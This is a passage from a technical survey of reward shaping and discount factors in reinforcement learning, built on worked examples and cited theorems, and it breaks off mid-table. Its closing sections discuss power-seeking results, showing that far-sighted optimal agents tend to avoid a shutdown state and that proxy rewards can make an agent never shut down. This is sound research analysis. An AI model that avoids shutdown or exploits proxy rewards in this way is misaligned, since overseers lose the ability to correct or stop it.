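Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the mismatch by the agent's horizon. With a potential of 2 and a goal worth 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 waits if γ′ is above 0.95, and an agent with γ = 0.99 waits if γ′ is above 0.995. Such a mismatch could easily happen by accident, for example if the simulator computes the shaping term with a fixed γ′ and an engineer later lowers the learning algorithm's γ to make training more stable.

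When γ′ is lower than γ and the potential is positive, the extra reward is negative and acts as a penalty on each step. Suppose γ is 0.99, γ′ is 0.9 and the potential is 2 all along a 10-step route to a goal worth 1. The agent then effectively loses 0.18 on each of the first nine steps. These losses total about 1.56 after discounting, which is more than the goal's discounted value of 0.91. If the agent could crash at once and end the episode without a penalty, crashing would be better than following the route to the goal.

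The sign of the potential also matters. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the undiscounted difference in potential equals a shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, plus a small penalty for being far from the goal. This penalty pushes the agent towards the goal, which is probably why many designers who leave out the discount never notice a problem.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

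An *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes that it is roughly optimal for some reward function and a given γ, and infers what that reward function might be. Potential-based shaping limits how much the algorithm can learn, because a reward function and its shaped versions lead to the same behaviour. This ambiguity does little harm when the assumed γ is correct, since all of these versions then rank policies in the same way, but they no longer do so when γ is wrong.

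Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with a three-state environment. The agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. The shaping adds γ₁x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts x from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel if the agent discounts by γ₁, but if it discounts by γ₂, they change the value of going through the middle state by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, where x can be as large as we like.

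For example, suppose the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0, with γ₁ = 0.9 and x = 2,000. Entering the middle state adds 1,800 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 2,000. At γ = 0.9 the detour is still worth 0. At γ = 0.899 it is worth 2, so the agent takes it. An observer who sees this and assumes γ = 0.9 would look for a reward function that favours the detour at 0.9, but the agent's actual reward function favours the direct route there.

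In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in γ, an algorithm cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers has the right optimal policies. They presumed that a small error would still lead to similar policies, but their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed either. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and almost all pairs lie close to 0.5. In any environment where actions make a difference, if the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, no algorithm based on a standard model of choice can guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward function.

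This worst-case result shows that some reward functions lead to large errors. The three-state example suggests that these functions may involve huge rewards that almost cancel, so an algorithm biased towards simple reward functions might rarely produce one. The result is still a problem for learning what people value, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. By contrast, a wrong guess about how noisy a person's choices are does no harm in the most common noise model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely.

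Restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem, but only if the true reward function is among those that remain. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewarding a single transition and nothing else, and state that γ then no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true in deterministic environments, but not in general. Suppose the maze robot is rewarded only for leaving the last room, and must choose between a certain escape on move 10 and a coin toss that decides whether it escapes on move 1 or move 20. The coin toss is better at γ = 0.9, and the certain escape is better at γ = 0.999.

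Even an algorithm that assumes the correct γ can guarantee its result only for that γ. If an engineer infers a reward function from people whose discount factor is 0.9 and then trains a robot on it with γ = 0.99, the robot may learn to do something those people would not want.

### Episodes that end

The proof dropped the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) because it shrinks to zero on an infinite trajectory. If the episode ends after N steps, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and therefore on what the agent does.

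*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore chooses the first, despite its lower original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

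Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last transition, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over. The solution in the 2017 paper is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last shaping term is then −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels whatever the agent had gained by moving to a high potential or lost by moving to a low one. With this fix, the two end states are worth 0 and 100 again.

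A nonzero final potential is sometimes harmless. Klassen's slides illustrate the theorem with a short row of cells in which the end state has a potential of 9. Because there is no discounting and only one end state, the final potential adds 9 to the return of every finished episode. At γ = 0.9, it would add 5.9 to an episode of four steps and 3.1 to one of ten steps, which would act as an extra reward for finishing early. Grześ shows that in games with several learning agents, a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

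Time limits make the problem common because they can end an episode in any state. In the earlier example, the agent is beside a goal worth 1, in a state with a potential of 2, and discounting is correctly matched. If the episode stops after T steps and the final state keeps its potential, waiting until the end returns 2γ^T − 2, while entering the goal returns −1. Waiting is better if γ^T is above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that includes every time limit up to 68 steps. A longer limit shrinks the leftover 2γ^T term, and setting the potential to zero at the cutoff removes it.

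How to treat the cutoff depends on why there is a time limit. If the limit is part of the task, nothing that happens afterwards counts, and the potential at the cutoff should be zero. If the task would continue and the engineer stops the episode only to restart training from a fresh position, many learning programs add an estimate of the return that would have followed. That estimate already has the potential of the last state subtracted from it, so the shaping term should keep its ordinary value. Setting the potential to zero in this case would penalise the agent for being in a promising state when the episode stopped.

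### Potentials that change during training

With Grześ's fix, the same cell can have a potential of zero if the episode stops there and its usual potential otherwise. This is allowed because Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that shaping with a time-varying potential, γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), also preserves the optimal policies. The proof uses the same telescoping sum and requires only that the potential used when the agent arrives in a state be the same as the one used when it leaves.

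If a program updates a state's potential between the agent's arrival and departure, the values used at those two moments differ, and the difference stays in the return. A similar mismatch can occur when an agent learns from stored experience, because old transitions carry shaping rewards from an outdated potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise the shaping term during training and finds that existing theory offers little direct guidance on how such revisions interact with stored experience and with neural networks. According to the review, some potentials only appear to change. For example, a potential that depends on which step of a plan the agent has reached is a fixed function if we count the step as part of the state.

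In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, in which the designer supplies an arbitrary extra reward as advice. A second learning process adjusts a potential Φ(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state, until γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) matches the advice on average. Because the shaping term had the form of a difference in potential, any advice was supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

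Other researchers later found a flaw in the proof, and the loop example shows that the result itself is false. If the advice is a bonus of 1 for each round of the loop and γ = 0.99, the agent in effect receives that bonus once the potential has settled, and looping forever is optimal. The original proof, for potentials that depend only on the state, worked because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state. When the potential also depends on the action, shaping subtracts different amounts, which can change how the actions rank. The agent can correct for this by adding Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions, but once the potential has settled, this cancels the advice completely.

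To encourage exploration, researchers often give an agent *intrinsic motivation*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states or for finding things it can't yet predict. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that such bonuses can also change the optimal policies. Earlier shaping results did not cover many of these bonuses, because the bonus often comes from a complex model that is still training.

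The guarantee can be extended to these bonuses. At time t in an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards still to come add up to γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t. If the expected value of this sum does not depend on the action the agent takes at time t, the bonus can't change which action is best. A program can ensure this if it adds each bonus as it arises and subtracts them all at the end of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 with 20 steps to go requires a final deduction of 8.2. At γ = 0.99 with 500 steps to go, the deduction is 152, and a penalty that large might make learning harder.

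Bahrpeyma also describes work by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) that combines exploration bonuses and reward shaping in a single framework. The framework treats learning as part of the problem the agent has to solve, so the state includes what the agent knows so far. A potential can then depend on knowledge, such as the number of rooms of a maze that the agent has seen. The telescoping sum applies as before, so a bonus in this form encourages exploration without changing which way of exploring is best overall, whereas a plain bonus for each new room might change it.

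### The same optimum at a different speed

Designers add shaping terms to make learning faster, but these theorems only compare optimal policies, so they don't guarantee that shaping helps. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most reports of faster learning come from small problems, and that work on robots has mostly relied on ordinary shaping terms.

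A 2003 result by Wiewiora explains why shaping's effect on learning speed varies so much. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated returns, potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the initial estimate for every action in state s. If Φ(s) equals the best achievable return from s, the learner starts with the correct value for that state. Ng and colleagues recommended potentials that approximate this return. On a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds about eight times in ten, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

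Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail if the learner's initial estimates don't suit it. They used the best achievable return as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, which gave every optimal move a shaped reward of zero and every other move a negative one. The learner soon found a good route when its initial estimates were zero, but it had still not converged after 100,000 steps when they were −1 or +1.

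The learner's first update causes this. When all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the estimate for an action rises if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. If Q₀ is too high, even the best action's estimate falls at first, so the learner tries every alternative. A Q₀ that is too low can let a poor action's estimate rise, and the learner then keeps repeating that action. A constant step cost has a similar effect to a high Q₀ because it pushes all rewards below the threshold.

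Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises every reward before the last one by b without changing the optimal policy. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual step reward cancels both sources of error.

They tested this on a grid at γ = 0.95, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, they tried three initial estimates, and in each case only the matching value of b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. They also tested neural networks on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the reward is −1 per step. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved this task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced. Offsets of b ≤ 0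 improved on learning without shaping, while positive offsets left performance close to zero. In theory, the choice of offset does not change the optimal policies in any of these tasks.

The offset can also mislead the learner when an episode times out. In the grid task with a step cost of 1, the matching offset lowers the potentials by about 20. Because the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode, the last transition carries a shaping reward of about +20, even if the episode ended only because it reached the 250-step limit. A learner that doesn't observe the time remaining may credit this reward to the cell it was in. Some of Müller and Kudenko's runs kept returning to such a cell, while others found the goal very quickly.

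Discounting also limits how well a potential can guide the agent. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ has a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the potential has to rise by more than about 1.01 in a single step for the shaping reward to be positive. Leaving the discount out of the shaping term would reward every improvement, which may be part of why practitioners do it, but it would also bring back the problem of the agent waiting beside the goal.

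### How rarely a different reward is unhackable

Potential-based shaping preserves the complete ranking of policies. A designer could instead require only that the proxy and true rewards be unhackable, meaning that the proxy never ranks a policy above one that is better under the true reward. When the agent may use any policy, this weaker condition allows almost no additional proxies, because Skalse and colleagues proved that the two rewards must then rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

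The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each transition, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Suppose that two reward functions rank policies differently and that neither gives every policy the same expected return. Then some small change in the weights raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Since an agent that randomises can adjust its action probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, there are two policies whose weights differ by such a change.

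Allowing randomised policies can make an unhackable proxy hackable. In the cleaning robot example from the first section, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen was unhackable because the robot could only choose which rooms to clean. Suppose the robot can also randomise, so that it cleans the attic, worth 1, with probability one half and otherwise does nothing. This policy scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The randomised policy therefore scores higher under the proxy but lower under the owner's reward, which makes the pair hackable.

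Together with Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorem, this gives a complete list of useful proxies that are unhackable over all policies. Each can be made from the true reward by multiplying it by a positive number, adding potential-based shaping, redistributing rewards between the possible outcomes of an action, or combining these changes. The list generally does not get longer if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that take every action at least 1% of the time, because small policy adjustments in every direction are still possible.

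The theorem does not apply when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues show that unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward can then exist, as in the attic and bedroom example. In a finite set, policies that differ in true return differ by at least some minimum amount, so a small enough change to the reward can't reverse the order of any two of them. A neural network that outputs action probabilities is not restricted to a finite set of policies, because training can shift those probabilities by any amount.

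## Theorems on what a longer or shorter horizon does

If the rewards stay the same while γ rises from 0 towards 1, the optimal policy can change several times. In the loop example with a bonus of 1 and no step cost, it changed at about 0.717 and again at about 0.968. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that these changes eventually stop in any finite MDP, because at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*. In the two-loop task, this policy is always going right. In the loop example it is looping forever, which the designer did not want. Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, but it can't correct a faulty reward.

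### Why the changes stop

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the proof in two steps. The first step shows that the ranking of two policies can change only finitely often as γ varies. A policy's return from a state equals its expected next reward plus γ times its expected return from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and the solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 2γ/(1 − γ²) for the right loop. The difference between two policies' returns is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either at every γ or at only finitely many values.

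The second step uses the fact that a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, one of which is always optimal. There are therefore finitely many crossing points, and one of them is the largest below 1. Above it, the order of any two policies by value stays the same, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal throughout it. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi note in *What is your discount factor?* that the same argument divides the whole range of γ into finitely many intervals, each with an unchanging optimal policy. A computer can find the boundaries by solving for polynomial roots.

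The proof fails if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose option k is to wait k steps and then receive 1 − 1/k on every step forever. The best wait is about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. This wait grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so no single option stays optimal.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest long-run average reward per step. The converse is false, because a one-off loss lowers a policy's discounted return but not its long-run average.

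### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives a simple example of why a γ that looks high can be too low. An agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of ε on every step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place where it receives 1 per step. Staying is better exactly when ε is greater than γ^H. With ε = 0.5 and H = 10, walking is better only if γ is above 0.933. With H = 1,000, γ has to be above 0.9993, and if ε is also raised to 0.999, γ has to be above 0.999999.

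Random transitions can raise the threshold much faster. Suppose the agent must cross 20 cells, and each step either moves it one cell forward or sends it back to the start, with equal probability. The crossing takes about 2 million steps on average. If the reward per step is 0.5 for staying at the start and 1 on the far side, crossing is optimal only when γ is above about 0.9999995, and each extra cell doubles the required horizon.

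Several mathematicians have looked for a value of γ that is high enough for every task of a given size. According to Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, Gurvich and Miltersen, who wrote *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008), showed that it is enough for γ to exceed

1 − 1/((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²)),

where n is the number of states and M limits the size of the numbers that describe the rewards and probabilities. The two-loop task has three states and no reward above 2, so the formula gives a γ within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, or a horizon of nearly 5 billion steps. The actual threshold is 0.5.

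Grand-Clément and Petrik used number theory to obtain a bound. The last crossing point and 1 are both roots of the same polynomial, and distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. In the Gurvich–Miltersen formula, the logarithm of the horizon grows with n² times the logarithm of the largest reward. In the newer bound, the logarithm of the largest reward is multiplied only by n, although another term still grows with n².

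Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, removed roughly another factor of n from the logarithm. For tasks without chance and with whole-number rewards of at most W, they proved that γ is high enough above

1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n)),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For the two-loop task this gives a horizon of 960 steps. That is still far more than the task needs, but it is a usable number.

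The general bound can't be made small, because some tasks require a very long horizon. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites stochastic tasks with n states in which the required horizon is of the order of 2^(n/3). At 180 states this is about 10¹⁸ steps, and standard 64-bit floating point rounds the corresponding γ to 1. Even in deterministic tasks, the required horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n.

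A designer who cares only about the average reward can use a much shorter horizon. In a deterministic task, 8Wn³ steps are enough, or 432 for the two-loop task. The much longer horizons are needed to choose correctly between policies with the same average reward.

These are worst cases, and many tasks have a modest threshold. But a designer can't assume that either of the usual choices, 0.99 and 0.999, is close enough to 1 without examining the task.

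### Total reward in tasks with cycles

Many designers care about the undiscounted sum of rewards and discount only to make learning more stable. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that raising γ can fail to bring the discounted objective in line with the undiscounted one when the agent can return to earlier states.

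Their example has two states, A and B, and an end state. In A, the agent can stay or move to B, and receives −1 either way. In B, it can end the episode for a reward of −1 or go back to A for a reward of γ. Each round trip from A is worth −1 + γ², so going back and forth forever has a discounted return of (−1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²) = −1. Going to B and then ending the episode returns −1 − γ, which is worse, so going back and forth is optimal at every γ below 1. If the same rewards are summed without discounting, each round trip loses 1 − γ and the total falls without limit, while going to B and ending the episode gives −2.

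This seems to contradict Blackwell's theorem, but one of the rewards is itself γ, so raising γ also changes the task. Suppose the reward for going back to A is instead a fixed number ρ below 1. Ending the episode is then optimal when γ is above

(√(5 + 4ρ) − 1)/2,

which is about 0.966 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.997 for ρ = 0.99. Some γ is high enough for each of these tasks, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but no γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

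Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much total reward an agent can lose by training with discounting. One part of the limit shrinks as the learner's estimates improve. The rest is proportional to L(1 − γ), where L is the length of the longest possible episode, and better training can't reduce it. For episodes of at most 1,000 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts L(1 − γ) from 10 to 1. If the agent can repeat a cycle forever, L is infinite and the theorem gives no finite limit. The loss may still be small in that case, because an upper limit can be far above the true value.

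Their remedy is to leave γ unchanged and give the end state a value during training. In the example, if that value is 2/γ, ending the episode from B returns −1 + γ(2/γ) = 1, while going back and forth returns 0. The right value depends on the task. In Cart Pole, where each step with the pole balanced earns 1, an end state worth more than 100 at γ = 0.99 would make it optimal to drop the pole as soon as possible.

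### From a time limit to an endless task

A time limit and a discount factor both set a horizon, and *turnpike* theorems connect the two. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, study value iteration, which finds the best action with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on. For each γ below 1, there is a number of steps called the *turnpike integer*. When at least that many steps are left, the algorithm's choices are also optimal for the endless task. An agent can therefore plan that many steps ahead, take the first action and plan again without losing any return.

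Denis's example shows how large this number can be. Suppose staying pays 0.5 per step and the place that pays 1 is 10 steps away. With n steps left, walking is better when

γ¹⁰ − γⁿ > 0.5(1 − γⁿ).

| γ | Steps that must remain for walking to be better | 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.934 | 67 | 15 |
| 0.93 | never | 14 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that plans 22 steps ahead makes the right choice, although the rule of thumb gives 100 steps. At γ = 0.934, the agent needs 67 steps, compared with 15 under the rule of thumb. The required number grows without limit as γ falls towards the indifference point at 0.933, because the two options become almost equal and small differences far in the future determine which is better. Feinberg and He discuss the conditions under which the turnpike integer stays bounded near such points. They also prove that for small enough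 γ it never exceeds the number of states.

A designer who replaces an endless task with a long time limit should therefore check how close γ is to an indifference point. The best behaviour in the final steps of an episode can also differ from the best behaviour in the endless task. For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent with 21 steps left does better to stay than to start its walk.

### A small reward for a means to an end

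In Denis's example, a high enough γ makes the agent walk to the place with the higher reward, as the designer would want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a case in which far-sightedness produces the worst possible outcome, because the proxy gives some reward for a step that is useful only for reaching the goal.

Their example has three states:

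- The *common state* has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.
- The *means* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The *goal* has a large reward M and always leads back to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy by that measure always moves on. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, that is 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

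Suppose the proxy mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state:

(1 − β)r + βV.

Here V measures how much an optimal agent gains by starting in that state, compared with its long-run average. The *degree of conflation*, β, is 0 if the proxy is correct and 1 if it rewards value alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that if β stays above any fixed positive level, however small, then for some large enough M and small enough ε, every policy with the highest average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1.

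The proof compares staying at the means with going round. We can set the proxy reward of the common state to zero, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the comparison. The means is one step from the goal, so its value exceeds the common state's by almost M when ε is small. Mixing in the value therefore adds almost βM to the proxy reward at the means, and an agent that stays there collects about βM − 1 on every step. An agent that goes round collects roughly M every 1/ε steps, or about εM per step. Staying is better if β is larger than ε and M is large enough to outweigh the penalty of 1.

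The result depends on two properties of the environment. A state with a high reward must be impossible to visit often, and a state with a high value but a below-average reward must be easy to occupy for long. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², which makes the environment extreme when the conflation is slight. For β = 0.1, the goal must be worth more than 900 and the return trip must take more than 30 steps. For β = 0.01, these thresholds rise to 90,000 and 300 steps. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so milder environments may also cause the failure.

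Potential-based shaping can use the same information about value without this problem. It rewards the agent for the change in potential when the agent arrives at the means. Staying there afterwards earns γΦ − Φ, which is negative when Φ is positive and γ is below 1.

Conflation can also arise when a program learns a proxy from people's choices. Someone choosing between two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Under the standard model, the choice is explained by reward already in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, each clip is a single transition and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, this leads to the worst outcome even when the environment is not extreme, because M only has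 to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 at ε = 1/15.

### The same proxy with discounting

Marklund and colleagues work with average reward, which gives the distant future full weight. The outcome is different if the agent discounts. To illustrate the problem, they use a proxy that is correct everywhere except at the means, where it pays M/20 instead of −1. Suppose the return trip is so slow that its rewards are negligible. An agent at the means can move on and collect M once, one step later, or it can stay and collect M/20 on that step and every step after it. Staying is better if

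(M/20)/(1 − γ) > M,

that is, if γ is above 0.95. Below 0.95 the agent moves on to the goal, as the designer wants. Above it, the agent parks at the means and earns the lowest possible true average.

The size of M cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two proxy rewards. If the reward for the means is one-twentieth of the reward for the goal, the failure occurs at horizons longer than 20 steps. If it is one-hundredth, the threshold is a discount factor of 0.99, or a horizon of 100 steps.

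A faster return trip raises the threshold, because moving on then also leads to further visits. Solving the equations for both policies gives an indifference point at

γ = 19/(20 − 19ε).

| Average wait in the common state | ε | γ above which the agent parks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.951 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.959 |
| 25 steps | 0.04 | 0.988 |
| 19 steps or fewer | 1/19 or more | never |

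With a wait of 100 steps, an agent trained at γ = 0.9 does what the designer wants, but an agent trained at γ = 0.99 parks one step from the goal. The second agent parks because its horizon is long enough for the small repeated rewards to add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. Someone watching it might mistake this for short-sightedness and raise γ further, which would not fix the problem.

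Lowering γ would be a fragile fix, because in the loop example the robot failed to reach its goal at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. It is safer to remove the reward for the means to the goal or make it potential-based.

### When a shorter horizon protects against errors

A lower γ can also help when the reward is right but the agent's estimates are wrong. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found this in Tetris, where the natural discount factor is 1 because a cleared line counts the same whenever it happens. Their algorithm, which approximated the value of each board from a few features, cleared slightly more than 20,000 lines per game on average with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, but about 4,000 with γ = 1.

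They split the possible loss into two parts. The *discount error* comes from solving the problem with the wrong γ, and it grows as γ falls. The *approximation error* comes from inaccurate value estimates, and it shrinks as γ falls because each estimate depends less on the others. In one of their examples, with a true γ of 0.9 and small errors at each step, the standard upper bound on the combined loss is lowest when the algorithm uses a γ of about 0.8.

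Petrik and Scherrer don't consider this a full explanation, because they also show that the standard bounds greatly overstate the error when γ is close to 1. They suggest that a lower γ helps in Tetris because rewards are sparse. A player clears a line only once every 2.5 pieces on average, while the approximation adds an error at every step, so lowering γ removes more error than reward.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar trade-off for an agent that plans with transition probabilities estimated from limited data. When γ is low, fewer policies are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, so the planner has fewer chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data. The best planning horizon therefore gets longer as the agent collects more data.

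Petrik and Scherrer's algorithm benefits from a lower γ only because its estimates are imperfect. The benefit in the three-state example is different, because there perfect estimates lead the agent to park. Proposals to train language models with short horizons mainly address this second problem, a reward that leads to bad behaviour when a model pursues it over many steps.

### Changing the reward to suit a short horizon

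If a learner works well only at a low γ, the designer can alter the reward so that a short-sighted agent acts well over the long run. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) prove that for tasks with a time limit, a suitable replacement reward exists at any γ above 0. In general, this reward has to depend on the time step as well as the state.

If the reward at delay t is divided by γ^t, discounting cancels the division, and the discounted return equals the undiscounted sum of the original rewards. This is exact but impractical over long episodes. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away would have to be about 38,000 times as large, which would undo much of the stability that the low γ is meant to provide.

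Tessler and Mannor instead train a program to find a replacement reward. The program compares pairs of past trajectories and adjusts the replacement until the trajectory with the higher total under the original reward also has the higher discounted return under the replacement. They tested this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, except in a puddle, where each step gives −0.5. When γ is below about 0.7, the optimal policy under the original reward stays in the puddle until time runs out, for a total of −11, whereas the best possible total is −6.5. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method improved results at discount factors up to 0.99. Above 0.99, learning became unstable, and the replacement reward did not fix this.

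They also give an upper bound on the damage from inaccurate transition probabilities. For a given error and a long episode, the bound is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest replacement reward. If that reward stayed the same, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 would reduce the bound by a factor of 110. However, replacement rewards that make up for heavy discounting may need to be much larger, which would cancel some or all of the reduction.

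### Discounting when an agent can't represent every policy

Blackwell's theorem and the turnpike results assume that the agent can choose its action in each state independently. Naik and colleagues' objection to discounting in endless tasks, introduced in the background, applies when a neural network or some other limit prevents this independent choice.

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms that look identical to it, so it has to press the same button in both. The red button gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The blue button gives 0 in the first and 1.2 in the second. At γ = 0.5, red has the higher return from the first room (1.33 against 0.8) and blue has the higher return from the second (1.6 against 0.67). No policy available to this agent is best from both rooms, so "maximise the discounted return from every state" has no solution. An agent that could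 tell the rooms apart would press red in the first and blue in the second, which is best from both.

The designer can restore a single objective by giving each starting room a weight. One natural choice is how often the policy visits that room in the long run. The expected reward is then the same on every step and equals the policy's average reward, so the discounted return is that average divided by 1 − γ. The divisor is the same for every policy, so γ has no effect on the ranking. Blue ranks higher at every γ, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5. This is why Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward directly.

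Their objection is weaker for tasks with a meaningful starting point. If the agent always starts in the first room and early rewards really are worth more, the discounted return from that room ranks the two buttons. The conflict also disappears in this example when γ is above 0.833, because blue is then better from both rooms. An engineer who uses a high γ to approximate average reward may therefore never notice the problem, although the required γ depends on the task.

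### Far-sighted agents and open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that when γ is close enough to 1, optimal policies for most reward functions steer towards parts of the environment that keep more long-run outcomes available.

Suppose an agent can go left to a single end state, where it remains forever, or right into a hallway that leads to three other end states. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, so left and right are equally likely to be optimal. When γ is close to 1, only the end states matter. The best of the four is on the right with probability 3/4, so three-quarters of the reward functions make it optimal to go right. If the left end state represents shutdown, most of these reward functions make it optimal to avoid it.

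The theorem assumes a finite environment, a reward that depends only on the current state and an agent that acts optimally. The larger set of outcomes must also contain a copy of the smaller one, as the three end states on the right do. "Most" means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the side with more outcomes as favour the other.

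Critics object mainly that designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. If a designer gives the switched-off state the highest reward, a far-sighted optimal policy will go there, whatever would be optimal under other rearrangements. Training also may not produce an optimal policy. The theorem gives a reason to expect an agent to keep its options open when nothing is known about its reward, but it is weak evidence about an agent whose reward and training are known.

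Marklund and colleagues describe another way an agent could come to avoid being switched off, which doesn't depend on most reward functions having the same effect. Suppose the designer wants the agent to shut down, and the proxy reward gives a little for each step towards shutdown. Shutting down ends these rewards. If the agent can repeat the steps, a long enough horizon can make it optimal to keep repeating them and never shut down.

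## Numerical methods for mapping optimal policies

The examples so far have been small enough to solve with a short formula. In larger tasks, a computer has to find the policy regions. It can do so because a given policy's return is linear in the weights of the reward terms when γ is fixed, and a ratio of two polynomials in γ when the weights are fixed. The effect of the weights is easier to map than the effect of γ, because linear functions are easier to work with than ratios of polynomials.

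### Feature totals

Suppose the reward on each step is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers describing what happened on that step:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K.

In the loop example, one feature is 1 when the robot reaches the goal, another is 1 when it completes a round of the loop, and a third is 1 on every step. Their weights are G, b and c. A policy's *feature total* μᵢ is the expected discounted sum of φᵢ under that policy, so its return is

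J(π) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Kμ_K.

At γ = 0.9, the two pure routes have these totals:

| Route | Goal | Bonus | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
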